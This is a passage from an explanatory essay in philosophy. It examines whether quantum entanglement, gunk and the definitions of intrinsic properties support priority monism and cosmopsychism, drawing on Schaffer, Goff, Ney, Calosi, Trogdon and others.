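The philosopher of physics John Earman has a more radical objection, which Calosi discusses. He thinks the debate about holism should focus on measurable quantities instead of states. Physicists can build every measurable quantity of the pair out of quantities that belong to A and quantities that belong to B. The pair's total spin, for example, is A's spin plus B's. On Earman's view, the whole would exceed the sum of its parts only if some quantity couldn't be built this way, and entanglement alone doesn't create such a quantity. This seems to narrow Schaffer's conclusion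 without removing it. The pair has no new kind of quantity, but the states of its parts still don't determine which row of the table the pair is in.

### From two particles to everything

Schaffer's argument requires the whole universe to be entangled, so a single entangled pair does not help the cosmopsychist. *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming* (2013) points out that two particles in the singlet state can form a holistic system that is only a separable part of the universe.

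He gives two arguments for this. First, everything interacted in the Big Bang, which almost certainly produced entanglement, and Schrödinger's equation, the basic law for how quantum states change, preserves entanglement and tends to spread it. Second, if the universe has a quantum state at all, that state is almost certainly entangled, because nearly all possible states are. We can check this for two electrons. A state assigns four numbers, a, b, c and d, to the results 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the electrons are unentangled only if ad = bc exactly. For the singlet, ad is 0 and bc is −½, so it is entangled. The probability that a state chosen at random satisfies the equation is zero.

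Schaffer defines an entangled system as one whose state isn't a product of separate states for all its components. This is too weak for his purpose, because four electrons that form two unconnected singlets satisfy the definition, yet a pluralist could treat each pair as a basic object. Schaffer needs a universe whose state doesn't separate however it is divided in two. His mathematical argument seems to support this stronger claim too, since states that separate under even one such division are just as rare as states that separate completely.

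He does not need every particle to be entangled with every other. Pasqualini's *Quantum Entanglement, Internality and Dependence* describes a case in which one particle is entangled with a second and the second with a third, but the first and third are completely uncorrelated. The joint state of all three still doesn't separate.

The more serious doubts concern what quantum mechanics describes. Calosi identifies four assumptions behind Schaffer's argument: a quantum state describes something real, entanglement reveals a property of the whole that the parts don't fix, the universe has a quantum state, and nothing undoes its entanglement. Each of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics bears on at least one of these assumptions.

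Some interpreters of quantum mechanics think that a quantum state is only a tool for calculating the probabilities of measurement results. *Manifesting the Quantum World* (2014) takes this view and rejects the idea of a quantum state for the whole universe. In Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation, systems have properties only in relation to other systems, and there is no system outside the universe for it to relate to. Similarly, in Simon Kochen's interpretation, a system has definite properties only when another system "witnesses" them, so the universe has none, even though its parts do.

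In collapse theories, measuring A turns the singlet into either |01⟩ or |10⟩. Both satisfy ad = bc, so neither is entangled. If collapses happen throughout nature, they might break the universe into separate pieces. Calosi suspects the matter is more complicated, because plenty of entanglement survives in collapse theories.

Bohmian mechanics seems to favour pluralism. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave function guides the particles' motion. If positions are fundamental properties, then the particles that have them should be fundamental objects, by the second premise at the start of this section. Some Bohmians also treat the wave function as a law of nature. On their view, it doesn't describe a property of the universe, so Schaffer's argument lacks its starting point.

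The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics gives monists their strongest support. In it, the quantum state of the universe never collapses, and every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch. But Calosi argues that this interpretation supports a different monism from Schaffer's, because on its leading version tables and people are patterns in the universal state rather than parts of it. Waegell and McQueen add that some many-worlds theories have no universal wave function, and that in these theories the states of the parts settle the state of the whole.

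Monism may also have support from a less popular source, superdeterminism, on which the choice of what to measure isn't independent of the thing measured. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) finds that one superdeterministic theory has a holism that supports priority monism, but that the theory is ambiguous about what is fundamental.

### Matter without smallest parts

Schaffer also has arguments that don't depend on quantum mechanics. One is about "gunk", matter in which every part has smaller parts. Pascal imagined something like this, with a miniature universe inside every atom, another inside each of its atoms, and so on forever. A few physicists have seriously suggested that the layers of structure might never end. Schaffer concludes that gunk is at least possible.

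A gunky universe would be no trouble for a monist, since the whole would still be there to be basic. A pluralist would have three options:

- Each thing depends on smaller things without end. In that case nothing is basic, and Schaffer thinks that existence would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved".
- The smallest things are basic in our universe, but something else is basic in gunky ones. Schaffer finds this disunified, because he thinks that the rules about what depends on what should be the same in every possible world.
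- Parts of some middling size are basic. But in a uniformly pink ball of gunk, no size smaller than the whole ball stands out.

Nobody knows whether our own universe is gunk, but if it is, micropsychists have a problem too, since there are no smallest minds from which to build larger ones. To draw a conclusion about our universe from the mere possibility of gunk, Schaffer needs to assume that whichever of monism and pluralism is true is necessarily true, and that something must be basic in every possible world. Leibniz accepted the second premise but concluded that gunk is impossible, because he thought everything must rest on simple things. Schaffer has independent reasons for believing gunk is possible, but one of them is that people can conceive of it, and he grants that this doesn't prove it is possible.

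In a companion argument, Schaffer says that even if entanglement turned out to be something else, there could be a universe with properties its parts don't fix. The whole would be basic in that universe. Since what is basic doesn't vary between possible worlds, the whole is basic in ours too.

Pluralists seem able to copy this argument. A universe could also be a mere heap of unconnected grains, and Schaffer allows that common sense puts the grains of a heap before the heap. If the grains would be basic there, parts should be basic in our universe too. Schaffer would reply that wholes always fix their parts but parts don't always fix their wholes. He thinks wholes fix their parts because having a red part, say, is a property of the whole, so no duplicate of the whole could lack one. But this is also true of a heap, and it doesn't make the heap seem prior to its grains.

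### One field in a space of 3N dimensions

Wave function monists go further than Schaffer and say what the one fundamental thing is. Goff describes it in *Quantum Mechanics and the Consciousness Constraint* as a field in "configuration space", where each point corresponds to a complete arrangement of particles. A particle has three coordinates in ordinary space, so the configuration space for N particles has 3N dimensions. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ particles, by a common rough estimate, so its configuration space would have about 3 × 10⁸⁰ dimensions.

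Many people would treat configuration space as a device for keeping track of particles in ordinary space. Wave function monists think it is the fundamental space, and that ordinary space and its particles depend on the field, if they exist at all. The extra dimensions represent entanglement. Suppose two particles are each equally likely to be found at place L1 or place L2, but are never found at the same place. A field in ordinary space could represent that both places are equally likely, but not that the particles are never found together. In configuration space, the field is zero at the points for (L1, L1) and (L2, L2) and non-zero at the points for (L1, L2) and (L2, L1).

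Goff's first worry is that the facts about the wave function don't guarantee that there are tables. He thinks that for there to be a table, some table-shaped region of ordinary space must resist penetration, so that a cup doesn't fall through it. Goff argues that the facts about the wave function don't guarantee this because they don't include distances in ordinary space. For example, two particles at (1, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0) are 5 units apart. In configuration space, the pair corresponds to a single point, (1, 0, 0, 4, 4, 0). We can calculate the number 5 from its coordinates, but that space has no two locations that correspond to the two particles and are 5 units apart. Someone could accept every fact about the wave function and deny, without contradiction, that anything in three dimensions resists penetration.

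Alyssa Ney, who defends wave function monism, proposes that particles are parts of the wave function, which makes her view a kind of priority monism. The difficulty is that the parts and the whole are in different spaces. Ney answers that parts and wholes don't need to share a space, since "egalité" is part of the French national motto and mottos aren't in space. Goff replies that this example doesn't show the same is true of things that *are* in space. If one spatial thing could be part of another without sharing a space with it, then an object in one universe could be part of an object in a separate one.

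His deeper objection is that calling particles parts of the wave function, as Ney does, doesn't explain why they are nothing over and above it. A monist could believe that the wave function produces particles as new things, much as some nineteenth-century philosophers thought that matter produced irreducible minds. The particles would then depend on the wave function but be additions to it, and the wave function would no longer be the only fundamental thing. Ney needs an explanation that rules this out, and constitutive cosmopsychists need the same kind of explanation for human minds.

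### The consciousness constraint

In an earlier paper, Ney suggested that wave function monists might not have to account for three-dimensional objects such as tables, and could revise their idea of what scientific evidence is. Goff partly agrees, because if our evidence ultimately consists of experiences, their causes might be very different from the objects we seem to see.

The argument requires the experiences to be real. Goff proposes a "consciousness constraint", on which a theory of reality fails unless it guarantees that some of our "phenomenal concepts" correspond to something real. These are the concepts people use to think about an experience in terms of how it feels. Physicists can revise the ordinary concept of time, but Goff thinks nobody could discover that being in pain doesn't feel like anything. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett reject this special treatment of experience,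 so the rest of the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

According to Goff, the usual theories of consciousness face problems if only the wave function exists. Some physicalists define pain by its role in connecting bodily damage to avoidance, but without three-dimensional objects there are no bodies to damage. Dualists could posit laws that link the wave function directly to experiences. They would then struggle to explain perception, which normally involves objects that affect a person's brain.

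A panpsychist could say that the wave function has an experiential nature of its own. Physicists don't know the intrinsic nature of either particles or the wave function, so Goff looks for problems only in the wave function's structure. He considers a simplified case in which all of the field is at one point, so that every particle has a definite location. The panpsychist then has to explain the first of these facts by means of the second:

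- F1: there are many conscious particles with definite locations.
- F2: there is one high-dimensional space, with a property at one of its points.

F1 and F2 have such different structures that it is hard to see how F2 could account for F1. Goff thinks that nothing is required for there to be N conscious subjects except that there be N conscious subjects, so redescribing F1 won't help. One could identify the subjects with dimensions of the space, but then the field's location in the space would make no difference. The space also has three dimensions for every particle, which makes it awkward to match subjects to dimensions.

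A cosmopsychist doesn't have to believe in conscious particles, and could try to explain human minds directly from the wave function. This avoids F1 as Goff states it but leaves a similar mismatch, because billions of people who live in three dimensions would still have to come from one field that isn't three-dimensional. Goff says this is stranger than the usual cosmopsychist picture, in which a universe and its conscious parts share a space. He offers the argument tentatively and accepts that he can't definitively rule out that F2 grounds F1.

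Goff suggests that panpsychists may do better to believe in matter in ordinary space and treat the wave function as a law about what matter can do. This makes it easier to find a place for consciousness in quantum mechanics, but it resembles the Bohmian position on which Schaffer's argument from entanglement can't be made. It may therefore also remove the main physical reason for attributing consciousness to the universe as a whole.

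### When monism and the wave function get in each other's way

Calosi (2025), in *The One Magic Wave*, finds a conflict between the main arguments for the two halves of Ney's view. The quantum argument for priority monism relies on the principle that the state of a whole fixes the states of its parts, but not the other way round. Ney's main argument for the wave function is that it gives a "separable" world, in which the states of the parts do fix the state of the whole. These principles contradict each other when applied to the same entangled pair.

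Calosi tries to repair the view on Ney's behalf. In configuration space, facts about the field's values at two different points could together determine the states of both particles and the state of the pair. These facts would be about the wave, not the particles, so there would be no contradiction. But the wave could not have parts of its own in configuration space, because those parts would determine everything and so look more basic than the whole. Calosi also doubts that this weaker kind of separability can support Ney's original argument.

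There are two further problems. First, everything in three dimensions, taken together, would be a proper part of the wave. Under a standard principle, a whole must include something besides any one of its proper parts, but on Calosi's repaired version nothing would be left over. Second, if a particle is in a room and is part of the wave, the wave seems to be at least partly in the room, although it was supposed to exist in a different space.

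Calosi doesn't regard any of this as a refutation, and suggests alternatives. One is to treat the whole of spacetime as the fundamental object, with regions as its parts and the quantum state describing its properties. This seems to fit cosmopsychism better than a wave in 3N dimensions does, because the one bearer would contain brains in the ordinary sense.

### Relations or mutual dependence instead of a whole

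A realist about quantum states can still refuse to make the whole basic. Philosophers discuss these matters under the name "quantum holism", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics*, they have understood the term in several different ways. Pasqualini sets out three accounts of entanglement:

- Structuralists take it to be a fundamental relation, at least as basic as the things it relates.
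- Monists take it to be derivative, because it comes from the whole to which the related things belong.
- Coherentists take it to be mutual dependence, so that A depends on B and B depends on A, with no need for anything more basic than either.

All three accounts are consistent with the table of electron pairs. Structuralists can say that the rows differ in how A and B are related, and coherentists can say that neither electron has its nature apart from the other. Coherentism breaks Schaffer's rule against circles of dependence, but Schaffer assumed that rule, and entanglement, which holds in both directions, gives coherentists some reason to question it.

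The monist's best reply is that a whole explains why its parts are connected. Ismael and Schaffer's *Quantum Holism* defends a "common ground" explanation of this kind. When two distant events keep matching, people look for a common cause. Similarly, when the states of two things can't be specified separately, we should look for one thing underlying both. This preference is reasonable, but it assumes that the relation needs an explanation. A structuralist can treat the relation as basic, just as a monist treats the state of the universe as basic.

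People who believe that physical things have an inner experiential side also disagree about where this side belongs in quantum mechanics. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) attribute phenomenal aspects to quantum systems in particular states, and to the events these systems produce when they interact. They think panpsychists are wrong to attribute anything mental to quarks and photons. A quantum system can be larger than a particle but far smaller than the universe.

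### How far physics favours one bearer

If quantum states describe something real, the singlet state is good evidence that the states of separate particles and the distances between them do not fix everything else. This is a problem for a micropsychist who holds that the world is made of particles that each have their own nature independently of the others.

The case for a single bearer is weaker. It requires an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which the universe as a whole has an entangled state, and a preference for basic wholes over basic relations or mutual dependence. No experiment has settled either question, so rejecting priority monism doesn't contradict any result in physics. It is still a serious option, and some version of monism is perhaps the most natural one on the many-worlds interpretation.

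Schaffer's conclusion also doesn't establish the cosmopsychist's by itself. The minus sign in the singlet and the total spin of zero are both parts of a mathematical description, so by Chalmers's definition they are structural properties. Entanglement could therefore show that some of the world's *structure* belongs to the whole before it belongs to the parts, but quiddities are supposed to be non-structural. To assign quiddities to the whole as well, the cosmopsychist needs the second premise, that fundamental properties belong to fundamental objects, and this premise is not a result of quantum mechanics.

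## Whether a single bearer makes the argument for intrinsic properties trivially true

An electron repels other electrons, and it makes sense to ask what the electron is like apart from them. This is harder to ask about the universe. If the universe is the only fundamental thing, nothing lies outside it for it to repel, attract or be two metres from, so its total physical state depends only on how it is in itself. That state is therefore already intrinsic, and the claim that something fundamental has intrinsic properties is true even if the universe has no hidden qualities or experiences.

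Cosmopsychists who rely on the argument from structure use the need for intrinsic properties to show that there are quiddities, and they use priority monism to decide what has them. If monism supplies intrinsic properties by itself, the argument no longer gives a reason to posit quiddities. Whether monism does so depends on the meaning of "intrinsic", a word philosophers have had trouble defining even for ordinary objects.

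### Alone or in company

In *Natural Properties*, Sider attributes to Jaegwon Kim and Roderick Chisholm an early definition on which a property is intrinsic if an object could have it while nothing else existed. The property of being alone meets this definition but isn't intrinsic, because an object has it only if everything else is missing.

Rae Langton and David Lewis proposed a more demanding test in 1998. Wilhelm, in *Intrinsicality and Entanglement*, gives a full statement of it. An object is *lonely* if no contingent object wholly distinct from it exists, and *accompanied* otherwise. Contingent objects are those that might not have existed, so numbers, if they exist necessarily, don't count as company. Neither do the object's own parts. A property is independent of accompaniment if all four of these are possible:

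- A lonely object has it.
- A lonely object lacks it.
- An accompanied object has it.
- An accompanied object lacks it.

This test still lets in some properties that aren't intrinsic, such as being either cubical and lonely or non-cubical and accompanied. A lonely cube has this property, a lonely ball lacks it, an accompanied ball has it and an accompanied cube lacks it. So the property passes the test, but a lonely cube would lose it if a ball came into existence, however far away. Langton and Lewis therefore exclude disjunctive properties, meaning either-or combinations of more natural properties, and the negations of disjunctive properties. The remaining properties that pass the test are the basic intrinsic ones. Two objects are duplicates if they have exactly the same basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if duplicates never differ in whether they have it.

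The test is easier to apply to a simple universe. Suppose a universe contains only two particles, 3 metres apart.

| Property | Could a lonely object have it? | Could a lonely object lack it? | Could an accompanied object have it? | Could an accompanied object lack it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being 3 metres from another particle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consisting of two particles 3 metres apart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
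| Being all there is | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Each particle has the extrinsic property in the first row, and the universe has the other two properties. Its layout, in the second row, passes the test. The universe is a lonely object with this layout, and a universe whose particles are 5 metres apart is a lonely object without it. In a larger universe with a third particle a kilometre away, the first two particles would still form a pair with the same layout, but the pair would be an accompanied object.

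"Being all there is" fails the test for the same reason. A duplicate of the two-particle universe could be part of the larger one, and then it would not be all there is. The same applies to our own universe, so not quite everything true of it is intrinsic to it. A complete description of it would have to include "there is nothing else", which is partly about what lies outside it. This exception doesn't support the argument from structure, however, because nobody regards being all there is as a hidden quality.

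In one respect, the universe is a better candidate for having intrinsic properties than a ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) mentions the view that an object's shape depends on the curvature of the space around it, in which case even a ball's roundness would be extrinsic. But if the universe includes its own space, there is no surrounding space for its shape to depend on.

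### What monism does to the layout

A pluralist, who takes the two particles as basic, can agree that the layout is intrinsic to the pair. Having longer legs than arms, for example, consists in a relation among a person's own parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that most people have this property intrinsically. Lewis similarly thought that the distance between two particles doesn't follow from what each is like by itself, but is intrinsic to the two taken together.

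Intrinsic properties are therefore easy to find on any view, which is why Pereboom asks for absolutely intrinsic ones. On the pluralist's account, the layout is only relatively intrinsic, like the roundness of a ball. Each particle has the extrinsic property of being 3 metres from the other, and these extrinsic properties ground the layout of the whole.

A priority monist reverses the order, holding that each particle is 3 metres from the other because the universe is laid out that way. If dependence never runs in a circle, the particles' extrinsic properties can't also ground the layout. The universe's own extrinsic properties can't ground it either, because being all there is doesn't determine how far apart anything is. So the layout meets the definition of an absolutely intrinsic property, since it is intrinsic and no extrinsic properties of the universe or its parts ground it. But the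 layout is wholly structural, because we can describe it completely by giving the number of particles and the distance between them.

The charge of triviality is an inference from Pereboom's definition and Schaffer's monism. Mendelow's *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties* describes a similar case, a sphere with no parts. Its roundness can't come from relations among its parts, so it is absolutely intrinsic by Pereboom's definition, even though roundness is a geometrical property. A defender of Pereboom could perhaps dismiss the sphere as an unusual object, but a monist can't dismiss the universe. The universe has parts, but for the monist they depend on the whole, so they can't ground its layout.

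Monism also weakens Leibniz's complaint that a thing is extended only because of relations among its parts. A monist would say that the whole is extended first, and that we get its parts by dividing it.

Pereboom might escape by changing the definition. Mendelow reports that Pereboom used a weaker condition in 2015, on which an intrinsic property is "comparatively" intrinsic if purely extrinsic properties *necessitate* it, whether or not they ground it. The layout would then not be absolutely intrinsic, even for a monist. If two particles are 3 metres apart, the pair must have that layout, whichever grounds the other. But "purely" extrinsic properties must have no intrinsic components, and Mendelow finds this requirement unclear. On monism, a particle is 3 metres from another only because the universe has a certain intrinsic property. If that counts as an intrinsic component, the distance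 isn't purely extrinsic, and the problem returns. If it doesn't count, the condition may exclude too much. If the universe is in pain, every particle has the extrinsic property of belonging to a universe in pain, and this necessitates the universe's pain. The cosmopsychist would need some reason why pain is an intrinsic component and the layout is not.

Taking the layout as basic also raises a problem about what is possible. A pluralist can explain why the two-particle universe could have been different in exactly the ways it could, because it contains two particles and they can be any distance apart. Sider's *Against Monism* (2007) argues that monists have trouble explaining such facts about "statespace", the set of possibilities open to the world. In a follow-up, *Monism and statespace structure*, he accepts that monism can account for what we ordinarily believe, but only with some troublesome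 commitments. *Monism and statespace* (2013) replies by appealing to the world's properties instead of its parts. If this reply works, it strengthens the triviality charge, because the universe's structural properties would explain its possibilities without appeal to anything underneath them or to relations among parts.

### When the definition gives the opposite answer

So far the universe's physical state has passed the Langton–Lewis test easily. Trogdon argues in *Monism and Intrinsicality* that it fails if monism is true.

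Trogdon was responding to an objection by Sider. Sider used an older definition by Lewis, on which duplicates are objects whose parts match in their fundamental properties and relations. If only the universe has fundamental properties, a coffee cup has none, so it has no duplicates in Lewis's sense. Either the definition doesn't apply to the cup, or it counts all of the cup's properties as intrinsic, even being on the table, because the cup has no duplicates that could differ in them.

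The Langton–Lewis test has a different problem. Let D be the monist's one fundamental property, a complete specification of how the universe is. D ought to be intrinsic, because a fundamental property doesn't hold in virtue of any other property and so can't depend on how other objects are. But D passes the test only if an accompanied object could have it, which requires a larger world with a part that has D.

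Trogdon makes two assumptions that rule out such a world. One is that monism is necessarily true, so in any larger world, the properties of the parts derive from the whole. The other, which comes from Lewis, is that a fundamental property is fundamental wherever it occurs. If part of a larger world had D, D would be derivative there, which the second assumption rules out. So no accompanied object could have D, and the test counts D as non-intrinsic.

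This result is strange in the two-particle case, because adding a third particle a kilometre away seems to leave the original pair's layout unchanged. Yet on Trogdon's assumptions, if that layout is D, the pair can't keep it. Trogdon considers a similar objection from Ben Caplan, about a world exactly like ours but without Trogdon's left shoe. That world's fundamental property, D*, seems to occur in our world too, where it would be derivative. Trogdon replies that D* specifies exactly which parts there are, and our world has one too many. This shows that our *whole* world lacks D*. But everything in our world except the shoe seems to have just the parts that D* specifies, so it isn't clear that the reply shows that this part of our world lacks D* too.

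The monist has several ways to make D intrinsic again, and they have different consequences for the triviality charge:

- **Let fundamentality vary.** The pair's layout could be fundamental when the pair is alone and derivative when it isn't. Trogdon reports a consideration from Schaffer that might support this. The universe's layout would then pass the test as it did before, and the charge would stand.
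- **Make monism contingent.** Larger worlds could then contain parts with fundamental properties of their own. Trogdon later came to favour this view of monism, according to the summary of a 2017 article on PhilPapers. But Schaffer's argument from gunk needs monism to be necessary if it is true, so a monist who takes this route loses that argument.
- **Count fundamental properties as intrinsic by definition.** Trogdon's 2009 proposal does this. It avoids the problem directly, but it also makes the charge of triviality very hard to resist. If the universe has any fundamental property, it has an intrinsic one, whatever that property is like.

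Trogdon's proposal builds on an earlier definition that uses grounding in place of naturalness. On that definition, an object has a property intrinsically if the property is independent of accompaniment and so is anything that grounds the object's having it. *Intrinsicality, Independence and Grounding* identifies a weakness here. If nothing grounds a property, the second condition is met automatically, so the property only needs to be independent of accompaniment. For example, if the property of being such that there is a bear were ungrounded, a person who shares the world with bears would have it intrinsically. This example is artificial, but monists do claim that nothing grounds the state of the universe. Definitions of this kind can therefore count that state as intrinsic whatever its character.

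### Entangled parts and an unentangled whole

Quantum mechanics raises another problem for the Langton–Lewis definition. An electron that isn't entangled with anything has a spin state of its own. It may be up, down, or a superposition with fixed chances of each result, and measuring some other particle doesn't change those chances. Wilhelm argues that these states meet the definition and so are basic intrinsic properties. An electron in a singlet pair has none of them, because its chances change when someone measures its partner.

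Suppose that an entangled electron could have an unentangled duplicate. The duplicate would have one of the ordinary spin states, and the original would not. Duplicates could then differ in whether they have that state, so the state wouldn't be intrinsic, which contradicts the result of the test. If instead all of an entangled electron's duplicates are entangled in the same way, then duplicates never differ in whether they are entangled, so being entangled counts as intrinsic. That can't be right, since a lonely electron has nothing to be entangled with. Wilhelm thinks it is better to give up the definition, or to restrict it to properties outside quantum mechanics, than to reject unentangled duplicates.

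The two-particle universe avoids this puzzle if its particles form a singlet, because the pair has a definite state and there is nothing else for it to be entangled with. This seems to favour the monist, since "intrinsic" applies more cleanly to the whole than to either electron. The advantage is limited, because a copy of the pair in a larger world might be entangled with a third particle, and we could then ask whether that copy is a duplicate. More importantly for the cosmopsychist, the intrinsic state here is the singlet state, which physicists write down in full.

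Wilhelm cites a 2010 paper by Alyssa Ney for the view that physical theories that posit only intrinsic properties are preferable to those that posit non-intrinsic ones. A monist can satisfy this preference too easily. Even a theory made up entirely of distances between particles would posit only intrinsic properties if we treated all the distances together as one property of the universe, its layout. The theory would make the same predictions, and we would know no more about what the particles are like.

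### Asking for a non-structural property

The most natural reply to the triviality charge is that Russellian monists are looking for a quiddity, an intrinsic property that is non-structural by definition. The layout of the two-particle universe is intrinsic but structural, so it doesn't qualify, and whether the universe has a quiddity remains a substantive question.

This is correct, but it changes what the argument has to prove. A thing plausibly can't consist entirely of its relations to *other* things, since there would be nothing to stand in those relations. But the universe's structure isn't a relation to other things, so this doesn't show that anything must underlie that structure. A cosmopsychist needs the further principle that even a thing's internal structure requires something non-structural.

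The example of a polka-dotted surface may provide some support for it. Being polka-dotted is one of what Josh Parsons calls "distributional" properties, which are ways of filling an extended thing with colour, heat, density or the like. Trogdon uses the idea to describe the monist's D. Suppose we say only that a surface has two small round regions, 3 metres apart, that differ from everything around them. This is true of both two red dots on a white background and two white dots on a red one. A real surface must have specific colours in specific places, and the structural description leaves these out. By analogy, when we describe the two-particle universe, we say that two places differ from the rest of space, but not what fills them.

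The example shows what a non-trivial version of the argument would look like, but a structuralist can reject the analogy. We know that red and white surfaces differ because we can see both colours. Nobody can observe two universes with the same structure and different fillings, and a structuralist can say that there would only be one universe, described twice. A cosmopsychist who insists on two is assuming that quiddities exist. Even if something must fill the two places, it need not be an experience.

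It is also hard to define "structural" in a way that lets the reply succeed. Stoljar objects to reading it as "relational", because physicists do describe the one-place properties of the systems they study. His objection is stronger under monism, since all of the universe's fundamental properties are one-place. Chalmers's definition of structure as whatever we can state in spatiotemporal, mathematical and law-like terms works better. But Chalmers also holds that spatial words refer to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. Stoljar points out that the properties underlying the structure might then count as spatial themselves. If some hidden quality is what normally makes two things look 3 metres apart, then "3 metres apart" refers to that quality, and physicists have been describing it all along. One could answer that physicists describe only the property of having *some* property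 that causes these experiences. Stoljar finds this implausible, because it implies that physicists can't tell us what causes our experiences.

Stoljar's preferred version of Russellian monism starts from the modest claim that current science is incomplete, and that people are therefore ignorant of some properties relevant to consciousness. It doesn't use the distinction between structural and non-structural properties or make any claim about intrinsic properties, so the triviality charge has no force against it. It also gives cosmopsychists very little support, because the unknown properties might belong to neurons, and a future scientist might describe them in the ordinary way.

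### Asking what underlies the universe's tendencies

A cosmopsychist could instead apply the regress argument about dispositions to the universe's own states. Charge turned out to be a tendency to accelerate other things and be accelerated by them. The universe has nothing outside it to accelerate, but it still has tendencies, because its layout changes in regular ways.

Suppose one of the two particles is an electron and the other a positron, which has the same mass and the opposite charge. By Coulomb's law, each accelerates towards the other at about 28 metres per second squared when they are 3 metres apart. If both were electrons, they would accelerate apart at the same rate. The two universes could have the same layout at the start and still differ in what happens next, so the layout isn't the universe's total physical state. On the monist's account, the universe as a whole also has a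 tendency for its layout to shrink or to expand, and we can ask what about the universe gives it this tendency.

This version of the argument is less open to the charge of triviality than any version about intrinsic properties, because it doesn't depend on relations to other things. It also meets the objection that further structure alone might explain a tendency, as a chair's shape explains its discomfort. The two universes here have the same spatial structure, so if the particles have no hidden parts, any explanation of the difference would have to be something other than layout.

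But a tendency might need no explanation of this kind. In *Physics and intrinsic properties*, Esfeld (2013) sketches an ontology in which matter is "primitive stuff" spread out in space, and all the properties physics is committed to are dispositions that fix how the distribution changes. In classical mechanics these dispositions can be intrinsic properties of particles, while in quantum physics there is a single holistic property, or structure, that relates all matter. This is close to what a monist would say about the universe's tendencies, but it includes no experiential quality. The cosmopsychist has to argue that a holistic disposition of primitive stuff is impossible or at least unsatisfying, and the same point was already disputed for electrons.

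The universe may even be a harder case than an ordinary object. A glass is fragile while it sits safely on a shelf, and it is natural to think that something about the glass now accounts for what would happen if it fell. The universe's tendencies, however, show themselves all the time in how its layout changes. Someone who takes laws of nature to be summaries of what happens could therefore say that the two universes differ only in what they go on to do. That position has well-known difficulties, but a monist can hold it as readily as anyone else.

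A Russellian monist could also hold that the universe's properties have their effects essentially, so no quality could have come with different tendencies. This was one way to answer Howell's objection about mental causation. *Causal essentialism and mereological monism* presents an argument that such necessary connections might imply some form of monism, unless one of three ways of avoiding that conclusion works. A cosmopsychist might welcome this, because it would connect the regress to the single bearer. But if a property's tendencies belong to its essence, it is less obvious that a further quality is needed to explain those tendencies.

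### Relying on consciousness alone

The remaining reply argues from experience instead of from electrons, charge and layout. A cosmopsychist can say that people know there is something non-structural because they have experiences, and no arrangement of things in space and time would be enough for an experience. The triviality objection doesn't affect this argument, because it starts from a particular non-structural property, however many structural properties also count as intrinsic.

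Whether experience is intrinsic is a separate question. Sider has argued that many everyday properties are extrinsic because they are "maximal", meaning that large parts of a thing with the property don't have it themselves. A rock minus a thin layer of its surface isn't a second rock, but the same lump would be a rock if the layer weren't there. Consciousness might also be maximal, since otherwise a person minus one fingertip seems to be a second conscious being in the same chair. Merricks, in *Maximality and Consciousness*, rejects the comparison with rocks and holds that being conscious is intrinsic. Stoljar thinks it is an open question whether experience is *absolutely* intrinsic.

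Cosmopsychists face a more specific difficulty. Treating experience as a quiddity was attractive partly because pain looks intrinsic. According to constitutive cosmopsychism, though, how much a tooth hurts depends on the state of the whole universe. Trogdon shows that if we combine monism with a grounding-based definition of intrinsicness, no property of any part is intrinsic, because every such property holds in virtue of D, and D isn't independent of accompaniment. A person's pain would then be as extrinsic as being two metres from the door. Its apparent intrinsicness would be an illusion, which the cosmopsychist could hardly use as evidence about the universe.

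Trogdon's solution is to count only grounds at the same "level", where two objects share a level only if they consist of the same number of smallest parts. The universe has far more parts than a person, so a pain's dependence on the universe no longer makes it extrinsic, and monists and pluralists can agree about which properties of people are intrinsic. This seems to preserve the ordinary judgement that pain is intrinsic. But it requires matter to have smallest parts that can be counted, and one of Schaffer's reasons for monism is that matter might not have any. Calling a property intrinsic in this sense also tells us much less than it was supposed to, since the property could still hold entirely because of something other than the person who has it.

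In one respect the universe is better suited than a particle to be the bearer of experience. Mendelow, drawing on Langton and Lewis, proposes that a property is intrinsic only if an object's having it doesn't, by itself, guarantee anything about objects other than that object and its parts. He uses this condition to argue against Pereboom that absolutely intrinsic properties don't guarantee experiences by themselves. The condition is a serious obstacle if the property belongs to an electron, since people aren't parts of electrons. But people are parts of the universe, so the condition allows an intrinsic property of the universe to guarantee that someone has a headache, although it doesn't explain how.

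A cosmopsychist who relies on consciousness alone no longer has a reason, independent of the hard problem, to think that matter has a hidden nature, however "intrinsic" is defined. They start from the same place as a dualist. To conclude that the universe is conscious, they need priority monism, as well as the principle that fundamental properties belong to fundamental objects and the claim that experience is fundamental. Physics does not describe what an electron is like in itself, but that would no longer be a reason to attribute experience to anything without a brain.

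## Whether a conscious universe is a simpler hypothesis

A panpsychist who starts from human consciousness still needs a reason to attribute experience to things without brains. Goff argues that doing so is the simplest guess about what other matter is like. Most of the debate about his argument concerns panpsychism in general, but a cosmopsychist must also show that one conscious universe is a simpler hypothesis than many conscious particles.

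A theory can be sparing with at least four things:

- kinds of property, such as mass, charge or experience
- fundamental things, whether particles, souls or a universe
- basic laws and grounding principles, meaning rules that nothing deeper explains
- content that no evidence calls for, such as an undetectable planet

A theory that is simpler in one respect is often more complex in another. In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2018), Goff points out that philosophers can interpret the same brain data in three ways. Materialists take the brain state to constitute the experience. Dualists take it to cause the experience, with the help of basic laws linking matter to mind. Panpsychists take the experience to be the brain state's intrinsic nature, so they don't need those laws, but this leads them to posit experience far beyond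 brains.

The result also depends on whether we count the basic concepts a theory uses, which philosophers call its ideology. *Measuring the simplicity of panpsychism* compares panpsychism with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. It finds that monistic panpsychism is simpler if we consider only what each theory posits, but loses this advantage once we count ideology too.

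### From brains to everything else

Goff gives a short version of his argument in Oxford University Press' *Are electrons conscious?* (2017). It comes to this:

1. Physics tells us nothing about the intrinsic nature of matter.
2. Some matter, the matter of brains, has an experiential nature.
3. We know nothing else about the intrinsic nature of matter.
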